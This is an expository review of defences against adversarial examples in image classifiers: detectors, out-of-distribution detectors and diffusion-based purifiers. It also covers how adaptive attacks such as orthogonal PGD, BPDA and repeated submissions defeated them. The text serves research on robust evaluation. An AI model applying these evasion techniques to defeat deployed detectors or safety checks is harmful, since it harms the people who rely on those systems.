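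A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an input and checks how far the logits shift. They reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it was catching two peculiarities of standard attacks. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while Carlini-Wagner images sit so close to a boundary that noise moves them back across it. An attack that instead tried to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class reduced detection to 17%. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%, because it had to loosen each threshold to limit the total number of false alarms. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%.

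Imitation threatens feature-based detectors in general, because if the features of an altered cat match those of a real dog, every statistic computed from those features will also match. The same approach defeated a generative classifier, which models how the images in each class are generated and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Its designers' attacks had failed to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero even with a budget of 25 colour steps, but Tramèr and colleagues succeeded every time with a budget of 8. The CIFAR-10 version modelled the features of an ordinary network instead of pixels, so fooling that network was enough.

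Another detector used two tests, chosen so that an adversarial image that passed one would fail the other. It rejected an image if random noise changed the model's prediction, which catches images close to a decision boundary, or if a deliberate attack needed too many steps to change the prediction, which catches images far from one. But an image can resist random noise and still be changed quickly by a deliberate attack. Normal images pass both tests this way, and Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial images often could too.

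*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, by Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), explains why designers' own attacks so often fail. These attacks usually optimise a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. If the weight is wrong, the attack may make an image look extremely normal to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly, or fool the classifier while the detector still flags the image. The right weight can also change during a single attack. Bryniarski and colleagues avoided the weight by working only on whichever condition the image did not yet meet, while disturbing the other as little as possible.

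They applied the method to four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants "honeypot" patterns in the classifier to lure attacks towards changes the detector can recognise. The second is a network trained on the classifier's hidden layers. The third compares the classifier's answer with that of a second classifier, which is given a transformed image. The fourth uses statistics from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives the randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepts the image.

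| Detector | Highest success its designers reported | Budget of 2.5 steps, 5% false positives | Budget of 8 steps, 5% false positives | Budget of 8 steps, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Hidden-layer network | 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Second classifier | 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column matters most because it shows that even a defender who rejected half of all clean images would have stopped only a minority of the attacks. The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. For the first two detectors, the original designers confirmed that the attacks worked on their own systems.

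### When evading the detector costs the attacker something

Some detectors do make attacks harder. Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences to survive. It has a separate detector for each class and trains each on adversarial examples, so that the "dog" detector learns to reject altered pictures of other things. At a false-positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8, their attack cut robust accuracy from the reported 30% to 11% for one version of the defence, and from 55% to 37% for another. Ordinary adversarial training does better than 37% without any detector.

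*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also applies adversarial training to the detector, using informed attacks. Such training is only as good as the attacks it uses. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training often failed to find adversarial examples.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) studies robots that use the camera image to predict a short future, as a list of numbers, before acting. If a planner or safety check relies on that prediction, an attacker can do harm by corrupting it through small changes to the image. The paper measures corruption as one minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean predictions, so 0 means no effect. Its detector reuses the prediction model's own denoising network, which responds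 unusually strongly to predictions unlike those the model normally makes. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 at the larger perturbation budgets.

The informed attacker maximised corruption minus a weight times the detector's score:

| Weight on evading the detector | Corruption | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaware) | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
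| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence holds because corruption falls as the attacker gets better at evading the detector. But the third row suggests otherwise. With a weight of 2, the attacker kept 56% of the corruption while the detector rated attacked predictions as more normal than clean ones about 69% of the time. An average corruption of 0.156 corresponds to a similarity of 0.844. That is below the 0.9 threshold in one of the paper's checks for flagging untrustworthy predictions, but above the 0.8 threshold the paper uses elsewhere.

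The test was also small, covering four simulated tasks on one model. It used three weightings of the kind of combined objective that Bryniarski and colleagues had shown to be unreliable, so a better attack might keep more of the corruption. But nobody tested whether the remaining corruption would make a robot fail. In a separate check, a program that guessed the task from the prediction was wrong only 12% of the time, even under an attack that ignored the detector.

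The trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe is real, though, and the reason for it also explains why image classifiers rarely benefit from one. Their attacker wants a prediction as far as possible from the correct one, and predictions that far off tend to be abnormal. An attacker on a classifier wants a cat labelled as a dog, and the features of a dog are normal. When they tried to steer a prediction towards a specific different scene, which would have been a normal prediction but a wrong one, the attack got only about a fifth of the way and the decoded pictures still showed the original scene. If better attacks could reach the target scene, a detector that looks for abnormal predictions would have little to detect.

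### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

A detector for foreign images computes its output from the pixels, so an attacker can target it directly. The attacker can alter a foreign image, such as a house number, until the detector accepts it as normal, or alter a normal image until the detector rejects it. The second attack does not require the classifier to mislabel the image, and it could make a system reject every input.

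In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) tested how well detectors separate CIFAR-10 from six other datasets when an attacker has altered all the images by up to 8 colour steps. Unlike Song and colleagues, they count an attacked picture of a cat as in distribution, so a perfect detector would accept it and leave the classifier to label it correctly. This conflicts with the goal of rejecting adversarial examples, so a good result here doesn't mean that the method catches them.

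The table gives AUROCs. The last column averages over clean images and five attacks.

| Detector | Trained on attacks? | Clean | PGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | No | 0.916 | 0.480 | 0.578 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.968 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | No | 0.966 | 0.785 | 0.813 |
| Curved feature spaces with Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.954 | 0.878 | 0.902 |
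| ATOM | Yes | 0.882 | 0.726 | 0.791 |
| ATD | Yes | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.874 |
| Sharpness-aware defence | Yes | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Without robust training, a detector based on the classifier's probabilities drops to chance, and distance-based ones lose much of their accuracy. ATOM and ATD are earlier methods that train on attacked images and also need a large extra collection of foreign images. The sharpness-aware defence does without that collection. It maps images onto two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and scores an input by its distance to a nearby training image. During training it uses attacked images and looks for parameters θ that solve, in simplified form,

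min over θ of (max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ))

Here δ is a change to the network's parameters, not to the image. Adversarial training tends to make the loss jagged, so a tiny change in the parameters raises it sharply. This objective favours flatter regions, where training settles more easily. But most of the benefit comes from the attacked images. The average AUROC falls to 0.804 without them, but is still 0.945 without the search for flat regions. The flat regions matter more at a fixed threshold, where they reduce the false-positive rate from 32.4% to 27.7% with 95% of positives detected.

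There is reason to suspect that an attacker who targeted the distance score would do better. The attacks Li and colleagues describe are standard ones that target the classifier instead, and raising the classifier's loss on a foreign image does not necessarily make the image look normal. In the table, a detector with no robust training averages 0.902 and beats ATD, which suggests that the attacks are a weak test of distance scores. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the new defence does slightly better under PGD (0.881) than on clean images (0.873), although a well-aimed attack should never help the defender. The paper also tests two stronger attacks that it calls "adaptive", and the AUROC stays above 0.93, but these attacks adapt only their step sizes and still target the classifier.

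### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner proposed rules for evaluating detectors that look obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of them. They recommended testing a detector against a strong iterative attack, not only FGSM, and then against an attack designed to evade that particular detector. Tests should cover more than MNIST, and designers should publish their code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten detectors. Designers should also report true-positive and false-positive rates separately, because an accuracy of 60% could describe a useless detector or one that catches some attacks without ever raising a false alarm. Preferably, they should include the true-positive rate when 1% of normal inputs are rejected.

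Athalye and colleagues added that a defence needs a precise claim about what attackers know and how much they may change an image. The claim shouldn't depend on limiting the attacker's computing time, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one is just as successful. Designers should also combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

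Some results show that an attack is malfunctioning, whatever success rate it reports. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not;
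- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The first of these appeared in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test of their transferred detector. Unusually large differences in success rate between similar attacks can also reveal mistakes. The designers' PGD attack on the detector that combined noise with counting attack steps succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and more than 32% with another. The usual difference is a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues checked the code and found that it left out a standard part of PGD.

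No fixed set of attacks can replace this kind of checking. Tramèr and colleagues used known tools throughout, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that informed attacks cannot be automated. Bryniarski and colleagues likewise warn against applying their method to new detectors without thinking about how each one works. Improving a useful attack objective always brings the attack closer to success, but many designers' objectives lacked this property.

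Without a mathematical guarantee, a tester also has to judge when to stop looking for stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps and restarted the attack ten times against the class-by-class detectors that had kept 11% and 37% robust accuracy, but this lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They judged that a much better attack was unlikely because the defence was simple and its gradients seemed sound, though they invited readers to look for one.

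## Can a suspicious input be repaired instead of rejected?

Song and colleagues also used their density model to repair images. Their purification method, PixelDefend, moves a suspicious image back towards the training distribution so that the classifier can still label it. It runs in front of an existing classifier.

### PixelDefend, one value at a time

For an input X, the ideal repair is the image X* that solves

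maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

where ε_defend is the defender's own limit on changes. If it is too small, the adversarial pattern survives, and if it is too large, the repair may change what the picture shows. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set it to 16 colour steps, twice the usual attack budget.

Each colour value has up to 33 permitted settings, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 33^3,072 possible repairs, a number with more than 4,600 digits and far too many to check. Following the gradient of the likelihood did not work either. Song and colleagues took ten images attacked with FGSM and ran L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method for problems with limits on each variable, from 100 random starting points per image. Most runs failed to make the image more likely, and many made it less likely. They attributed this to PixelCNN's rugged gradients. The model also treats the 256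 possible values of a pixel as separate categories, which probably adds to the problem, because a gradient method needs the likelihood to change smoothly from one value to the next.

PixelDefend instead goes through the picture in PixelCNN's own order, row by row, and settles each colour value before moving on:

1. Take the input value x and list the permitted values, from x − 16 to x + 16, cut off at 0 and 255.
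2. Run PixelCNN on the values already repaired to get a probability for each possible value here.
3. Replace x with the most probable value on the permitted list.

Suppose the input value is 140, so the permitted values run from 124 to 156. If PixelCNN considers 131 the most likely, PixelDefend replaces 140 with 131, and PixelCNN predicts all later values from the replacement. If the most likely value is 110, PixelDefend uses the most probable value between 124 and 156. The procedure is greedy because it never revisits a choice that makes later values less likely, so it doesn't usually find the best possible repair. The repaired images were much more likely than the attacked ones, but less likely than clean ones.

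PixelDefend also alters clean images, making them blander and more typical. An adaptive version therefore leaves an image alone if it is already likely. On CIFAR-10, it repairs only images above 3.2 bits per dimension, a measure on which lower numbers mean likelier images. Clean test images average 3.0, so some still get repaired. Song and colleagues say the repair is switched off when an image's probability is below a threshold, but that would repair normal images and ignore attacked ones. The rule makes sense if the threshold is in bits per dimension. They chose the threshold using known attacks, and acknowledged that this version is no longer strictly independent of the attack.

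### Results against attacks on the classifier alone

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8 colour steps. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% | 0% |
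| Adversarial training with FGSM | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| FGSM training and adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% | 70% |

PixelDefend alone raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Combining its adaptive version with FGSM training worked much better than either PixelDefend or FGSM training alone. Song and colleagues suggested that repaired images still contain traces of the attack, and that an adversarially trained network tolerates these traces better.

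PixelDefend was least effective at repairing the attacks that were easiest to detect. It recovered the right label for fewer than half of the FGSM and BIM images, but for about four in five of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. These last two attacks push an image only just across the boundary between two labels, so even a slight repair can move it back.

The comparison with adversarial training makes PixelDefend look better than it is. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but attacked it without the purifier, so PixelDefend's 46% applies only to attackers unaware of the purifier. Adversarial training has no separate component to overlook, so its 32% comes from attacks on the whole defence. Song and colleagues also varied the budget during training, and their 32% is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a similar defence at the same budget.

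### Three reasons to expect safety, and the attack that followed

Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the purifier and the classifier together, and they gave three reasons to think such an attack would be hard. First, they had tried one themselves. They wrote out the whole repair as one very deep network and ran BIM on it, but the gradients shrank to almost nothing on the way back through so many steps. After about ten hours of computing for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. Second, gradient methods had already failed to maximise PixelCNN's likelihood. Third, the purifier and the classifier have separate parameters. Song and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack it.

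Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend in 2018 and reduced its accuracy from the reported 46% to 9% with the same limit on perturbation size. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than the classifier alone.

They avoided the vanishing gradients by not computing them. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x. PixelDefend moves no value by more than 16 steps, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that g returns its input unchanged:

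∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the real purifier on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the repaired image, and applies that gradient to the unrepaired one. The resulting direction is slightly inaccurate, but it is good enough for the attack to work over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward calculation still has to use the real purifier. When they replaced it there too, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

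The other two reasons don't apply to this attack either. It doesn't maximise PixelCNN's likelihood, so the rugged gradients don't matter. PixelDefend always returns an image for classification, however unlikely the input was, so the attacker doesn't have to satisfy two separate models and only needs the repaired image to be misclassified.

### Why a missing gradient is not protection

A gradient helps an attacker search for adversarial examples. If a defence makes the gradient useless but doesn't change the labels the model assigns, every adversarial example is still there, and the attacker just needs another way to find one.

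Athalye and colleagues describe several ways in which defences spoil gradients, often by accident, and a way around each:

| What spoils the gradient | Example | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative | Rounding colours, JPEG compression | Use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random runs |
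| A long chain of calculations | Repeated optimisation inside the defence | Use BPDA, or rewrite the search in terms of other variables |

Simpler repairs than PixelDefend failed in the same way. One defence cropped, compressed or smoothed images, or rebuilt them from patches of clean pictures. Its strongest versions had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a smooth stand-in for the repair step and averaging over its random choices. Another defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

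### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion models revived purification because they are trained to remove noise. In DiffPure, the method that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed, the defender first buries the adversarial pattern in random noise and then has the diffusion model remove all the noise together. The first step turns the input x into

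x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where the noise is Gaussian and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* grows. For CIFAR-10 they used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 40 colour steps, five times the attacker's budget of 8.

Nie and colleagues proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never increases as noise is added. With enough noise, the two distributions become nearly indistinguishable. But noise also hides what the picture shows, so the defender has to choose a noise level t* high enough to mask the attack and low enough to preserve the subject. The theorem applies to whole distributions and doesn't guarantee that a particular picture of a cat will still show a cat after repair.

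In its initial evaluation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture and no extra training data had 65.24% robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against the purifier and classifier together.

Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure also isn't fitted to one type of change. In another test, a classifier trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, but only 19.2% under L2 attacks and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels sideways. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks.

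### What stronger tests left of DiffPure

DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them normally takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which needs little memory but introduces numerical errors. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradient with a few large steps in place of the many small ones, so they could differentiate through them directly. Using PGD and averaging over 20 random runs, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

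In the same study, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, the attack that had broken PixelDefend. BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, which is probably too crude an approximation when the purifier adds so much noise. A defender who tested only with BPDA would have concluded that DiffPure was very robust.

*ADBM* (2024) used full gradients with many random samples and attack steps, and its estimate of 45.83% is close to Lee and Kim's. But these tests still left out part of the risk. DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same image can be labelled correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once misses the risk of an attacker resubmitting it. If an image fools the system on 10% of random draws, a single test will miss the failure 90% of the time. An attacker who can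 submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected several errors in earlier gradient calculations, including a rounding mismatch that made the forward and backward calculations use slightly different time steps. They then counted repeated attempts. The table shows how the estimate for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 changed.

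| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD through a shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, PGD with full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack with corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, ten purifications that must all give the right label | 17.19% |
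| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier than the first two, but its size doesn't explain the drop, because a larger classifier did slightly better under Lee and Kim's attack. The majority vote changes the defence so that the defender purifies each image ten times and returns the most common label. A single lucky draw therefore no longer helps the attacker.

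The robust accuracy of a newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, fell much further. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but their software did not compute the second derivatives that the guidance requires, so the attack had no useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues included those derivatives and measured 2.73% when all 128 purifications of an input had to be classified correctly, and 25.78% with a majority vote.

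Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, which are harder for noise to hide than speckle. They limited these changes with a measure of how different two pictures look to people, rather than with an L∞ budget. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The attacker has different limits here, so this result doesn't directly refute claims about an L∞ budget of 8, but purification is supposed to work without knowing what kind of change the attacker will make.

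### Does the noise repair the image or only confuse the attacker?

Nie and colleagues found early evidence that much of the robustness comes from randomness. When they used a deterministic version of the same process to remove the noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, at 90.79%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws as well as the model, and found that they could do little to remove the perturbation. The paper concludes that purifiers resist attacks mainly because randomness keeps attackers from finding an effective attack direction.

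As with dropout, randomness can make attacks harder, especially if the attacker has only one try. PixelDefend is based on a different explanation, that the purifier undoes the damage by returning the image to where the training data lie. The deterministic tests suggest that diffusion purifiers do this much less reliably than their original results implied.

### Purifiers in 2026

Recent designs try to get more robustness from the noise without losing the image's content. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure. At that noise level, DiffPure's diffusion model could no longer recover a recognisable panda from one example. During denoising, NADD pulls the image towards a random point at a set distance from the input, far enough to avoid copying the attack but close enough to preserve the subject. It stops pulling before the last steps. When the pull continued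 to the end in a test, the model rebuilt the adversarial pattern and robust accuracy fell close to zero.

They compared NADD with adversarial training and with Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats the cycle of noise and denoising eight times. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, using the same classifier architecture:

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training listed | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
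| Lee and Kim | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |

NADD appears to do better than adversarial training under AutoAttack and worse under PGD. An attacker can choose either attack, so each defence should be judged by its lower figure. By that measure, adversarial training leads with 63.38% against 59.52%, and newer adversarially trained classifiers exceed 75%.

On ImageNet at a budget of 4, Nguyen and colleagues report a record of 44.23%, but they compare it only with adversarially trained models from 2021 or earlier. They tested ImageNet only with AutoAttack, which on CIFAR-10 had overestimated NADD's robustness by nearly 12 percentage points compared with PGD. The figures don't include repeated submissions, and they leave to future work any attacks tailored to the added noise and the pull.

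Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, return to something closer to PixelDefend's original problem. They look for the image x that minimises

‖x − x_adv‖² / 2σ² + λR(x)

where x_adv is the input and R(x) is high for images that the diffusion model considers unlikely. PixelDefend's fixed limit of 16 steps becomes a penalty that grows with distance. To decide where to move the image, TARO denoises it at two or three noise levels. The high-noise version keeps the overall structure and little of the attack, while the low-noise version keeps fine details but may keep the attack as well. With two levels, TARO moves the image towards

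coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

where γ sets how much detail to restore.

TARO improved on earlier diffusion purifiers against informed L∞ attackers, but L2 attacks were harder for it to defend against. Wesego and Rooshenas also found that a defence can look much more robust than it is if the attack doesn't differentiate properly through the repair's inner optimisation. Song and colleagues had the same problem with their own attack on PixelDefend.

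Keeping the exact purifier secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that, at a budget of 4, attacks prepared on one purifier worked against others 80.4% of the time on average.

### Who pays for a mistake

When a detector wrongly rejects a normal picture, it inconveniences the sender or whoever has to review the picture, but both know about the rejection, and the sender can try another picture. If a purifier damages a normal picture, the system returns a wrong label without warning, which harms whoever relies on that label.

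On CIFAR-10, rejection worked much better than repair against attackers unaware of the defence. The PixelCNN detector caught 99.7% of PGD images and rejected only 1% of clean ones, while PixelDefend recovered the right label for only 46% of BIM images and lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points.

Repair works better than rejection when the noise is harmless. Song and colleagues' detector would reject nearly all images with random noise, but the ResNet labelled 83% of them correctly after PixelDefend processed them. If a system has no fallback for rejected inputs, an imperfect repair may be more useful than a refusal.

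A detector with a fixed score returns the same result each time an attacker resubmits the same picture, and a run of rejections can alert an operator to an attack. A randomised purifier gives the attacker a new chance with every submission and raises no alarm by itself. A majority vote over several runs reduces this risk but multiplies the computation required.

Purifying an image even once is slow. PixelDefend chooses the colour values one after another, which takes much longer than scoring them. Even with stored intermediate results, it processed only 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a graphics card of the time. A 256 × 256 picture has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Nguyen and colleagues timed three other methods on ImageNet pictures of that size, using an H100, a much faster card. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image, Lee and Kim's eight-cycle method took 46.98 seconds,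 and NADD took 1.08 seconds. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use. At NADD's speed, a majority vote over ten purifications would take about 11 seconds if they ran one after another.

Testing a purifier takes far more computation than running it, because every attack step needs gradients through several random purifications. Researchers therefore use small samples, typically of 512 images, and Kassis and colleagues used 256. With 256 images, a one-percentage-point difference between two defences is fewer than three images.

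## Do adversarial examples really lie off the training distribution?

Purifiers such as PixelDefend and detectors that model normal data both assume that an attack moves an image away from where natural images lie. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call this the "off-manifold" conjecture. The data manifold is the thin region of pixel space on or near which natural images supposedly lie. *GradID* (2025) compares such a region to a crumpled sheet of paper in a room, which has only two dimensions even though it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it within the room.

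### Three claims

The conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the training distribution can mean that they have low probability under the true data distribution, that they lie off the data manifold, or that a particular trained model gives them low likelihood. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that each data point starts on a circle of radius 1, in the upper half 99% of the time and in the lower half 1%, and that a measuring error of typical size 0.01 then shifts it inwards or outwards. A density model fitted to these points learns that they form a ring but not that the lower half is rarer, and a fault in training makes it give low likelihood to points at the very top.

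| Point | True density | Position | Model's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the circle | Low | On the circle | Normal |
| Upper left, at radius 1.01 | Normal | Off the circle | Normal |
| Very top of the circle | Normal | On the circle | Low |

Without the measuring error, every data point would lie exactly on the circle, and any point off this manifold would have a true probability of zero. But photographs contain sensor noise, so nearly all of them probably lie slightly off any thin surface too. An image's true probability therefore depends on how far off the surface it lies, and in which direction.

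Detectors can measure only a trained model's likelihood. In the replication of PixelDefend's detector, some misclassified images had a higher likelihood under PixelCNN than the clean originals, which disproves the claim that adversarial examples must have low likelihood under that model. The other two claims remain open because PixelCNN's likelihoods for those images may be wrong.

### Standard attacks leave the manifold

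Testing the claim about the manifold directly requires data whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made such a dataset with a program that randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier with PGD, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. For each attacked image, they searched for the nearest image that the program could have produced from the same letter and font.

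The image on the manifold nearest to the adversarial example was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The same happened on real handwritten characters, where the manifold was approximated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

This is good evidence of where standard attacks end up, but it does little to explain why they work. Six numbers control the program's transformations, and each image has 784 pixels. A random direction in 784 dimensions has on average less than 1% of its squared length along any given six directions, so random noise would also leave the manifold almost at a right angle. Since classifiers tolerate such noise fairly well, leaving the manifold can't be enough to cause an error.

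The set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class may matter more. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies this set, which it calls the perceptual manifold. Across many models, photographs of other things were only slightly closer to the "truck" set than random noise was. The "truck" set evidently extends through much of pixel space, far from any photograph of a truck.

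Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold by adjusting the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real datasets, they trained a generator for each class and adjusted its input. An altered image counted only if its original label was still the most probable one under the true distribution. They found such errors in every dataset, though these were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Some of the generated images were irregular enough that they probably weren't on the true manifold.

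More training data reduced these on-manifold errors along with the ordinary test error, but hardly affected the success of standard attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new data. If so, they contain no abnormality for a detector to find. Adversarial training may not help much either, since *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that such training focuses on directions that leave the manifold.

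### Errors on the surface of a sphere

The clearest counterexample to the conjecture is artificial. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The data lie exactly on the two surfaces, spread evenly over each. After training on 50 million points, one network with two hidden ReLU layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

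*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) attacked a classifier trained to distinguish two concentric spheres. The attack was a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step, so the attacked point stayed on the data manifold, and it still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Every point on the inner sphere has the same true density, so even a perfect density model could not distinguish the misclassified points from the rest.

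A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so near. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10 and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the distance. The errors stay furthest from other points if they form a cap around a pole. But most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface must reach almost that far.

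Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this dataset, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example". They are more cautious about real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data, with an average distance of 6.59 from a data point to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of digits alone therefore does not make it inevitable that networks are as fragile as they are.

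It doesn't even force errors on the spheres. A simpler network with squared units solved the task perfectly when training data were unlimited. Trained on only a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. Linking all points closer than, say, 1.5 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated.

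*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows more generally that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on small subsets of the input space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees that one exists. The paper also constructs a provably robust classifier for data near low-dimensional flat subspaces. Natural images probably occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so the theory allows for a robust image classifier. Ordinary training may still fail to find one, as it did on the spheres.

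### Adversarial images from a generator

Defense-GAN puts the manifold idea directly into practice. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defence searches by gradient descent, from several random starting points, for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. They expected natural images to lie close to some output of the generator and adversarial ones to lie further away, so that the replacement would lose the perturbation.

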